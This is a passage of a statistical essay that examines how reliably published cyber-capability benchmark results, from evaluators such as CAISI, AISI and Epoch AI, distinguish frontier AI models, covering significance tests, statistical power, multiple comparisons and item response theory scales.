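CAISI's percentages correspond to 201 solved puzzles for GPT-5.5 and 187 for Mythos Preview, a lead of 14. When each model makes one attempt per puzzle, only the puzzles solved by exactly one model help show whether such a lead is more than chance. If the models were equally good, each of these puzzles would be equally likely to favour either one. McNemar's test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would then be.

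| Puzzles on which the models disagree | Only GPT-5.5 solved | Only Mythos Preview solved | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, the fewest possible | 14 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 40 | 27 | 13 | 0.04 |
| 124, expected if the results are unrelated | 69 | 55 | 0.24 |
| 182, the most possible | 98 | 84 | 0.3 |

The two published scores are consistent with every row, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5.5's lead is significant without the result for each puzzle, which CAISI doesn't publish.

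Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, had the same problem when reanalysing nine models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Only the totals were public, so Chandrahas had to use the weaker, unpaired test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang showing that paired analysis can be several times more powerful.

### Why overlapping intervals don't prove equality

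Two scores can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. Suppose two models score 60% and 70%, each with a standard error of 3 points. Their intervals run from 54.1% to 65.9% and from 64.1% to 75.9%, which overlap. The standard error of the difference is 4.2 points, so the gap is 2.4 standard errors and p is about 0.02. When two scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the gap is 3.9 times that error, but the difference is already significant at the 5% level when the gap is 2.8 times that error.

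Bars that show one standard error, like those on CAISI's cyber benchmark chart, can make a difference look more certain than it is. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 ± 1.1 and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 ± 1.1. The bars don't touch, but the 2.6-point gap is only 1.7 times its standard error, and p is about 0.1, even if the printed errors are right.

A difference that isn't significant doesn't prove that two models are equal. To show that they are equally good for practical purposes, a tester has to decide in advance the largest gap that would be unimportant, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses margins fixed in advance. With a margin of five points, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would fail this test on CTF-Archive because the interval extends to 12.5. The published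 scores therefore don't establish that GPT-5.5 is better or that the models are equal.

### Ten attempts at a cyber range

For samples as small as ten attempts per model, researchers can use Fisher's exact test, which counts possible outcomes instead of relying on a bell curve. In April, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. Fisher's test treats the total of five completions in 20 attempts as fixed and counts the ways they could be divided between the two models if the choice of model made no difference.

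There are C(20, 5) = 15,504 ways to choose which five of the 20 attempts succeed. In C(10, 3) × C(10, 2) = 5,400 of them, Mythos Preview gets three successes and GPT-5.5 gets two, and in another 5,400 the counts are reversed. Five successes can't be split more evenly between two models, so every possible outcome has a gap at least this large and p is 1. The result is no evidence that Mythos Preview is better.

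In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed the range in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. If those nine completions were distributed at random among the 20 attempts, the newer checkpoint would get six or more 18.5% of the time (31,060 of 167,960 possible arrangements). Doubling this to allow for a gap in either direction gives a p-value of about 0.37. The older checkpoint also completed three of ten, so comparing it with the newer one gives the same p-value. GPT-5.5's count had also risen from two to three since April, and AISI didn't explain why in its post.

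AISI took the newer checkpoint's results as a sign that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases". The completions of The Last Ones support this only weakly. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while the older one never did. If the older checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, p is 0.21 for that range alone and about 0.07 for both ranges together, so an improvement is plausible but not certain.

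The table shows how large a gap must be for Fisher's test to call it significant when each model has ten attempts.

| Completions by the weaker model | Completions the stronger model needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 or 5 | 10 |

The average number of steps can show a difference between two models that the number of completions does not. Bowley reports in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that Opus 4.6 averaged 15.6 steps, with a range of 11 to 22. If these figures come from ten attempts, that range suggests a standard error of about 1.1 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and reached all 32 in three of its ten attempts, so the other seven averaged about 18, and its standard error must be at least 2.2. The gap of 6.4 steps is then up to 2.6 standard errors, which is probably more than chance. Comparing only completions, three against none, gives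 a p-value of 0.21.

Mythos Preview's ten attempts are too few to show whether it is cheaper than a human expert. Bowley also reads its three completions as a 70% failure rate and, at an estimated $880 per attempt, calculates a cost of $2,900 to $3,500 per success. Bowley concludes that a human expert, at $1,750 to $2,625, would be cheaper. But three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the cost per success could be anywhere from about $1,350 to $13,200.

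### How many attempts a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a difference that really exists. Testers often aim for 80%. If the true success rates are a and b, and m is their average, the number of independent attempts each model needs is

n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)))² / (a − b)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power to 80%. By this formula, distinguishing a model that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time takes (1.379 + 0.563)² / 0.09, or about 42 attempts per model. Fisher's test is stricter and needs nearly 50. An institute that uses Fisher's test with ten attempts per model would detect this doubling of the success rate only about 12% of the time.

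| True success rates | Attempts needed per model |
|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 42 |
| 30% and 50% | 93 |
| 30% and 40% | 356 |
| 68.6% and 71.4% | About 4,200 |

The last row uses the scores of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on AISI's expert puzzles, which are consistent with 105 attempts per model. If those attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 6.3 points. The gap is only 0.4 standard errors, so AISI would need 40 times as many attempts to detect it reliably. But the attempts probably cover only 21 puzzles and aren't independent, so thousands more attempts at the same puzzles would reveal little about expert puzzles in general.

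At $85 per range run, AISI's figure for Opus 4.6, 42 runs with each of two models would cost about $7,100.

For benchmarks with many tasks, Miller reverses the calculation to find the smallest gap that a test can reliably detect. With K attempts by each model at each of n tasks and a paired analysis, it is

2.8 × √((variance of the true gap between tasks + luck_A / K + luck_B / K) / n)

where luck_A and luck_B are the average variances of a single attempt by each model. The table assumes that each model's chances of solving the tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5.

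| Number of tasks | Benchmark of that size | Detectable gap, one attempt per task | Detectable gap, five attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | CyScenarioBench | 57 points | 34 points |
| 41 | ExploitBench | 28 points | 17 points |
| 95 | AISI's puzzles in April | 19 points | 11 points |
| 285 | CTF-Archive | 11 points | 6 points |

Low statistical power also weakens claims that two models are alike. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed comparably to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four difficulty levels. The expert level has only eight tasks, with five attempts at each. Even if all 40 attempts were independent, AISI would miss a gap of about 31 percentage points one time in five. The finding is much better supported across all 70 tasks.

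### A gap of ten standard errors that may be much smaller

On ExploitBench, CAISI reports scores of 57.2 ± 1.1 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 ± 1.1 for GPT-5.5. The gap of 16.5 points is more than ten times its standard error of 1.6 points. If CAISI's reported errors were right for generalized accuracy, chance could not explain the gap.

But the printed errors appear to have been calculated as if related milestones were independent. If each of the 41 flaws were scored all-or-nothing, each model's score would have a standard error of 7.7 points. The difference would then have a standard error of 10.9 points, so the gap would be about 1.5 standard errors, with p about 0.13. The rough estimates between the printed errors and 7.7 points are 4.7 points for Mythos Preview and 3.4 for GPT-5.5, which make the gap 2.8 standard errors, with p about 0.005. Mythos Preview is therefore probably better at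 exploiting flaws like these, but the evidence is much weaker than the printed error bars suggest.

Lee and Brumley's separate ExploitBench runs strengthen the case. Mythos Preview reached at least tier 3, where an exploit controls objects inside V8's sandbox, on 35 of the 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so on 13. We don't know which flaws these were, but in the least favourable case for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 succeeded on all six flaws that Mythos Preview missed, and only Mythos Preview succeeded on 28 others. Even for that split of 28 to 6, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.0002.

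Standard errors are often too small outside cybersecurity too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Where they do, a gap must be 3.3 to 4.9 times the reported standard error to be significant, instead of the usual 1.96 times.

### Gaps too large for chance

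The difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's Sandbox Bench is large enough to distinguish from chance, even with only 22 targets. OpenAI reports that Astra broke ten targets and Sol broke one. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.004. Per-target results are missing, but a paired test gives 0.004 if Astra also broke Sol's one target and 0.012 if it didn't, so the conclusion is the same either way. The p-values don't account for differences in how OpenAI ran the two models, and OpenAI's card doesn't include the number of attempts each model had.

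Irregular's FrontierCyber is larger and gives a clearer result. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38.1%) and Sol solved 34 (15.0%). The gap is 23 points, with a standard error of √((0.381 × 0.619 + 0.150 × 0.850) / 226), or 4.0 points, and a 95% interval from about 15 to 31. Some challenges may not be independent because they share a target, but this clustering would have to almost triple the standard error before chance could plausibly explain the gap.

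Even if the overall difference is more than chance, the difference at a particular difficulty level may not be. Irregular reports that the success rate on Medium challenges rose from 15% to 30%. This rise would be significant in an unpaired test only if there were at least 58 Medium challenges. The three levels below Elite average 73 challenges each, but Irregular doesn't publish the number at each level.

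### What ten scenarios can show

CyScenarioBench is harder to judge. Astra's average success rate was 59% and Sol's was 27%, but both averages come from the same ten scenarios. Treating each scenario as a single pass or fail gives a standard error of 21 points for the difference, so the 32-point gap is 1.5 standard errors. This method exaggerates the uncertainty, because Irregular made several attempts at each scenario. Astra solved nine scenarios at least once and Sol solved six, but that difference is also inconclusive, with a p-value of 0.3.

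A paired test would use the ten differences between the models' success rates. Ten values give only a rough estimate of how much the differences vary, so the gap must exceed 2.26 standard errors instead of 1.96 to be significant. Astra's 32-point lead would be significant if the standard deviation of the differences were below 32 × √10 / 2.26, or about 45 points.

If Astra improved by 20 to 50 points on most scenarios, its lead would easily pass a test for chance. The lead would fail if Astra gained 100 points on three scenarios and about 3 points on each of the other seven. The average would be the same, but replacing those three scenarios with others could have produced a very different result. Irregular could settle the question by publishing 20 percentages, one for each model on each scenario.

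### Many comparisons at once

At a threshold of 0.05, about one in 20 comparisons between equally good models will look significant by chance, so readers who scan a large table for gaps are likely to find some that don't reflect a real difference. Holm's method corrects for this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and applying the strictest threshold to the smallest. With six comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05 / 6, the next below 0.05 / 5, and so on. The first comparison that fails and all those after it are not significant.

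CAISI's four complete scores on CTF-Archive form six pairs. Four of the gaps are larger than four standard errors and are clearly significant. In the fifth pair, Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2 by 9.1 points, or 2.2 standard errors, with p about 0.03. That would be significant as a single comparison, but it narrowly misses the 0.025 threshold that Holm's method for multiple comparisons sets here. Opus 4.8 may well be better anyway, since it also leads on ExploitBench, and a paired test might confirm the difference.

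Chandrahas applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs of models in the MMLU table. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant, although the benchmark has 14,042 questions. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o. Cyber benchmarks have far fewer tasks, so small differences in rank on them are even less reliable.

Chandrahas notes that the correction should count every comparison the tester made, including unreported ones. Readers of a system card usually don't know that number, but they can divide 0.05 by a result's p-value to find the maximum number of comparisons at which it would remain significant. Astra's lead on Sandbox Bench would remain significant with up to 12 comparisons, and its lead on FrontierCyber with millions.

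### Saturated tests and first successes

The six AISI puzzles that take human experts an estimated eight hours or more are saturated. Even with the 2.5-million-token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time too. Results on these six puzzles therefore wouldn't differ much even if one model were far ahead on harder tasks.

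Zero Energy became saturated as soon as a model solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that weren't interrupted, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. EconoTimes doesn't report how many attempts Sol had, but even if it had only two, its difference from GPT-6.2 Astra would be significant (p about 0.02). The test can't distinguish the two Astra models, however. The exact 95% confidence intervals for their completion rates are 74% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72% to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, so either could be noticeably more reliable than the other.

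A first-ever success can be weak evidence that the new model is better than the previous best. A model that completes a range in only 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts. If testers try enough models, one will eventually be the first to succeed, perhaps partly by luck.

Mythos Preview completed the cyber range The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. According to AISI, six earlier models had made 40 attempts between them with the full token budget, and none had completed it. This difference has a p-value of about 0.01, so Mythos Preview was very likely better than these models as a group. But the group includes several weaker models, so the result doesn't show that it was better than each one.

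### How evaluators and news outlets described the gaps

News outlets often turned small differences into rankings. Digital Watch placed GPT-5.5 "ahead of" Mythos Preview on AISI's expert puzzles without mentioning uncertainty. A subheading in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* mentioned only GPT-5.5's lead, but the article reported that the gap was within the margin of error and that GPT-5.5 might be the strongest model tested so far.

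After AISI's May tests, Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that the newer Mythos Preview "outperformed" both its earlier version and GPT-5.5. The newer version had more completions, but six against three doesn't establish that it is better. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* emphasised that the model had cleared all of AISI's simulations. AISI had only two simulations at the time, and the model failed in 11 of its 20 attempts at them.

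In July, The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* put GPT-5.6 Sol "ahead of" Claude Mythos 5 on The Last Ones. It gave no scores for either model, and both nearly completed the range, so readers could not judge the lead.

Epoch AI reports that sceptics of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview said GPT-5.5 was "on par" with it on a range of cyber benchmarks. This reasonably summarises the puzzle scores, although they don't prove the models are equal. It is wrong for exploit building, where Mythos Preview has a clear lead in Lee and Brumley's runs.

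The word "significant" can also mislead readers. CAISI calls GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models, and OpenAI describes Astra as "a significant increase" over Sol. Both statements are well supported, but neither organisation reports a significance test for them, so "significant" here means large or important. In the same system card, OpenAI also uses the word in its statistical sense, saying that a drop in Astra's score on hateful image requests "is not statistically significant". A reader could easily assume that OpenAI had tested the cyber results too.

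Irregular calls evasion "essentially unchanged" because the average success rate went from 51% to 52%, but the Atomic suite has only 22 challenges across three domains, too few to rule out a moderate improvement or decline. AISI is more careful in its July comparison of open and closed models. It treats its range results as weaker evidence than the puzzle scores because it has fewer ranges.

### When one success is enough for a decision

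Someone who has to decide how to protect a model might reply that most of these calculations don't matter for that decision. One verified success is enough to show that a model can build a working exploit for a real browser. Astra's exploit against the official release of a browser is just as dangerous even though OpenAI reported only one run. The decision doesn't depend on whether Astra is better than Sol, so it doesn't require a significance test between them.

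Attackers can also try again. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50, and at $85 per attempt, all 50 would cost $4,250. If a successful attack could cause great damage and extra safeguards are fairly cheap, a company or government shouldn't wait for a precise measurement of the success rate before adding them.

This reasoning is weaker if the model found a leaked answer, if the target differs from what the decision is meant to protect (for example, by lacking ordinary defences), or if a failed attempt would alert the defenders and end the attack. After GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin. That advice is justified even though Zero Energy is a single simulated network, because reviewing defences costs little compared with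 a successful attack.

One success can't support a claim about how often or how widely a model succeeds. OpenAI's first route to the Critical level requires working exploits in "many" hardened systems, and the two systems in its expert-led tests are too few to show that. OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as Critical is still a reasonable precaution, because underestimating the model could be much worse than applying stricter safeguards.

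A few failures don't justify relaxing safeguards. Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges in FrontierCyber, but that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 41% on challenges of that kind.

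## Can many benchmarks be combined into one cyber score?

Testers keep replacing saturated benchmarks, so comparing a model from 2024 with one from late 2026 requires linking results from different tasks. CAISI does this with item response theory (IRT), a method psychologists developed for scoring human exams.

### CAISI's capability scale

In CAISI's version, each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The model solves the task with probability

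p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

This is the logistic function. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and the odds of success, p / (1 − p), grow as ability rises above difficulty. CAISI can't observe ability (θ) or difficulty (δ) directly, so it estimates them by finding the values that best fit a table of which models solved which tasks.

CAISI reports ability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A 100-point lead multiplies them by 10^(100/400), or 1.78. If the weaker model has a 50% chance of solving a task, the stronger one has odds of 1.78 to 1, or a 64% chance.

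| Lead of the stronger model | Weaker model has a 10% chance | Weaker model has a 50% chance | Weaker model has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 16% | 64% | 94% |
| 200 points | 26% | 76% | 97% |
| 400 points | 53% | 91% | 99% |

CAISI shows its cyber scores only in a chart, but its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro gives numbers for a broader scale that covers cybersecurity and four other domains. CAISI put GPT-5.5 at 1260 ± 28, Opus 4.6 at 999 ± 27, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.4 mini at 749 ± 46, with 95% confidence intervals. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over DeepSeek multiplies the odds by 14. DeepSeek leads GPT-5.4 mini by 51 points, give or take 54 if the two errors are independent, so CAISI is right to call those two scores similar.

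### What the method gains

Suppose model A solves 50% of an old set of puzzles and model B solves 50% of a newer, harder set. A and B have attempted no puzzles in common, but model C has attempted both sets and solved 76% of the old one and 24% of the new one. If the puzzles within each set are equally hard, C is 200 points above A, and B is 200 points above C. B is therefore 400 points above A and should solve about 91% of the old set, which it has never attempted. CAISI's cyber scale uses the older benchmarks Cybench and CVE-Bench alongside ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, which helps link old models to new ones.

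The same reasoning can fill in missing results. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive puzzles and used IRT to estimate that it would score 32% on the whole set. IRT uses other models' results to estimate how hard the remaining puzzles are, then calculates DeepSeek's chance of solving each one from its estimated ability.

Such an estimate can be wrong if the results are missing for a reason related to the model's performance. The Stanford AIMS Lab advises testers who fill gaps in a table of results to consider why those results are missing. For example, if a model refused its hardest puzzles and the tester left them out, its estimated ability would be too high. CAISI doesn't explain how it chose DeepSeek's subset.

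### What the method assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that hacking is a single ability. If it were, the better of two models would lead on every cyber benchmark, apart from chance variation. But in CAISI's results, Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and trails it on CTF-Archive. If we treat all tasks within a benchmark as equally hard, the lead is about 116 points and the deficit about 39.

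A combined score falls somewhere between these figures, depending on the weights. Mythos Preview leads by about 38 points if both benchmarks count equally, but GPT-5.5 leads by about 20 if every task counts equally, because there are 285 puzzles and only 41 browser flaws. For its May scale, CAISI gave equal weight to each benchmark within a domain. That is sensible, but the ExploitBench score is more useful to a reader who cares mainly about exploits.

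CAISI also assumes that all tasks are equally informative, so two models that solve the same number of puzzles in a benchmark get the same credit, whichever puzzles they solved. But as the research institute Ai2 points out, some questions separate strong performers from weak ones better than others do. More elaborate versions of IRT estimate how well each task does this, and Ai2's version, BenchMIRT, also allows for several abilities. CAISI chose the simple version because it is easy to use and predicts results well.

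The third assumption is that outcomes are independent once ability and difficulty are known. ExploitBench's linked milestones clearly violate this assumption. CAISI also doesn't explain how it enters the benchmark's partial credit into a formula made for pass-or-fail results.

An exam board may have thousands of students' answers from which to estimate a question's difficulty, while CAISI fitted its overall scale to 35 models. Even if all 35 attempted a task once and each had an even chance of solving it, the standard error of the task's estimated difficulty would be about 59 points. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data the standard methods were designed for.

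UK AISI and CAISI had only ExploitBench results to place Kimi K3 on the cyber scale, so they gave it a wider confidence interval than the other models. The extra width accounts for the small number of tasks, but not for the possibility that K3 is unusually good or bad at exploits compared with other kinds of hacking, because the formula doesn't include such a difference. GPT-5.5 would have scored 116 points below Mythos Preview if CAISI had used only ExploitBench, and 39 points above it if CAISI had used only CTF-Archive.

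### The trend line and its band

CAISI draws a straight line through the scores of each country's frontier models, starting with OpenAI's o1. A model counts as frontier if its measured ability is higher than that of every earlier model from the same country. Measured ability includes some luck, so a model that scored high by luck is more likely to qualify.

The shaded region around the line is a 95% Working–Hotelling band. It covers the whole line at once, so it is wider than an interval for a single date. With ten frontier models, for example, the band would extend 2.99 standard errors to each side of the line, while an interval for one date would extend 2.31. CAISI describes the band as the region of plausible trend lines.

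The band shows uncertainty about the trend line, not the range in which the next model will score. Forecasting that score requires a wider range, because individual models would scatter around the line even if it were known perfectly. A new model above the band therefore hasn't necessarily departed from the trend.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into an index, mostly using scores that others had published. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its general index also builds on IRT but estimates a difficulty for each benchmark, whereas CAISI estimates one for each task. Epoch AI's approach can therefore include benchmarks for which only the average score is public.

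Epoch found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The lead in months is the model's distance above the trend line divided by the line's slope. If the true slope is shallower than estimated, the lead could be much longer, which probably explains why Mythos Preview's interval extends further above the estimate than below it. That whole interval is above zero, so there is good evidence of a jump, but the size of the jump is very uncertain.

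The index also depends on choices that are hard to express as an error bar:

- Epoch read some scores off published charts.
- Some benchmarks count single attempts, while others pool 8, 12 or 16. This does little harm as long as all models on a benchmark get the same treatment, because a lenient rule mostly just makes the benchmark easier.
- Epoch assumed that only 65% of ExploitGym's tasks can be solved, based on an estimate by the benchmark's makers. Mythos Preview's 157 solved tasks therefore count as 27% instead of 17%. Epoch reports that any ceiling of 50% or more gives similar results.
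- It left out Mythos Preview's three completions of Cooling Tower, because AISI hadn't published the average number of steps.

Published scores can also change after they enter an index. Epoch used the 36.7% from Anthropic's launch post as Mythos 5's score on CyScenarioBench, but Anthropic reported 47.0% on nine scenarios in its July system card.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

AISI measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person to complete. It timed experts on over a third of its puzzles and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes. A horizon in minutes is easier to picture than a score of 800, and the difficulty of a task doesn't depend on which other models have attempted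 it. But AISI acknowledges that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and that they easily complete others that people find hard.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. The horizon would grow to 2.8 times its length in a year at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes nearly five doublings, or 39 months at the old rate and 23 at the new one.

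Mythos Preview came out a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5 and could solve all of AISI's puzzles of eight hours or more. Part of that gain was catching up with other models, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest cyber model of its time. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded the revised trend, and AISI said in May that it couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. AISI's longest puzzle takes 12 hours, so the suite can't show at what puzzle length the two models become less reliable.

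AISI checked how much the February estimate depends on any single model by leaving out one model at a time, and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range isn't a confidence interval, because all the estimates are based on the same puzzles and human times.

Other groups' data give similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Changing the starting year affected this estimate more than omitting any one model affected AISI's.

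### What each interval includes

| Estimate | Published range | What the range covers | What can still shift the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's ability scores | 95% interval | Uncertainty in the fit, which grows when tasks are few | Choice and weighting of benchmarks |
| CAISI's trend | 95% band | Position of the line | Scatter of new models around the line |
| Epoch AI's lead over the trend | 90% interval | Epoch doesn't specify | Assumed ceilings, scores from different testers |
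| AISI's time horizons | Bands for 50% and 95% | Choice of puzzles and luck of the attempts | Errors in human times, the token limit |
| AISI's open-weight lag | 4 to 7 months | Different answers from two kinds of test | Chance, choice of comparison model |

The ranges have different confidence levels and describe different things, so a narrower range doesn't mean a better method. AISI explains most clearly what its ranges cover. They become very wide at the top for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because the puzzles are too short for these models.

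### What "months behind" hides

AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months comes from matching each open model to an older closed one, so the range is not a confidence interval. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Opus 4.6 from February on the puzzles and like Opus 4.5 from the previous November on The Last Ones. The estimated lag depends on when closed models were released. If GLM-5.2's true level lay halfway between the two Claude models, this method would still match it to one of them.

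The answer also changes with the tests, even for a single model.

| Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI's puzzles | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's five domains | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's cyber scale | About 4 months |
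| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's overall scale | About 6 months |

On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was already behind the frontier then. This result falls outside AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months, so readers who see only the headline will miss it. The two-month figure is the least trustworthy in the table because DeepSeek chose the benchmarks, whereas CAISI committed to its suite before seeing the results.

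A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed scores in *The Epoch Brief* of 157 for GPT-5.4 (March), 165 for Mythos Preview (April) and 171 for the leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. A model at GPT-5.4's level in April was one month and eight points behind the leader, while a model at Mythos Preview's level in October was six months behind but only six points short. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

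Z.ai's newer model GLM-5.3 scored 160 on this index, between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. This implies the lag that Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On its general index, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview, announced in April, and reported that both have strong abilities to build complete exploits without human help. This finding concerns the kind of attack the models can carry out, and it is compatible with Epoch's lower score for GLM-5.3.

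Finally, analysts measure the lag up to different dates. Epoch's lag of 6 to 7 months runs from the spring releases to October, although GLM-5.3 was already out by mid-September, when CAISI published an assessment of it. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on a general measure. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, exactly 93 days earlier, so Raschka seems to count up to the day of the comparison. A lag counted this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

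For defenders, the most useful end point for measuring the gap is the day the weights become public, because after that nobody can withdraw the model or enforce its safeguards. In December, AISI judged that the gap had broadly held, after finding Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5 from June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so defenders had about five months between Mythos 5 and the public weights.
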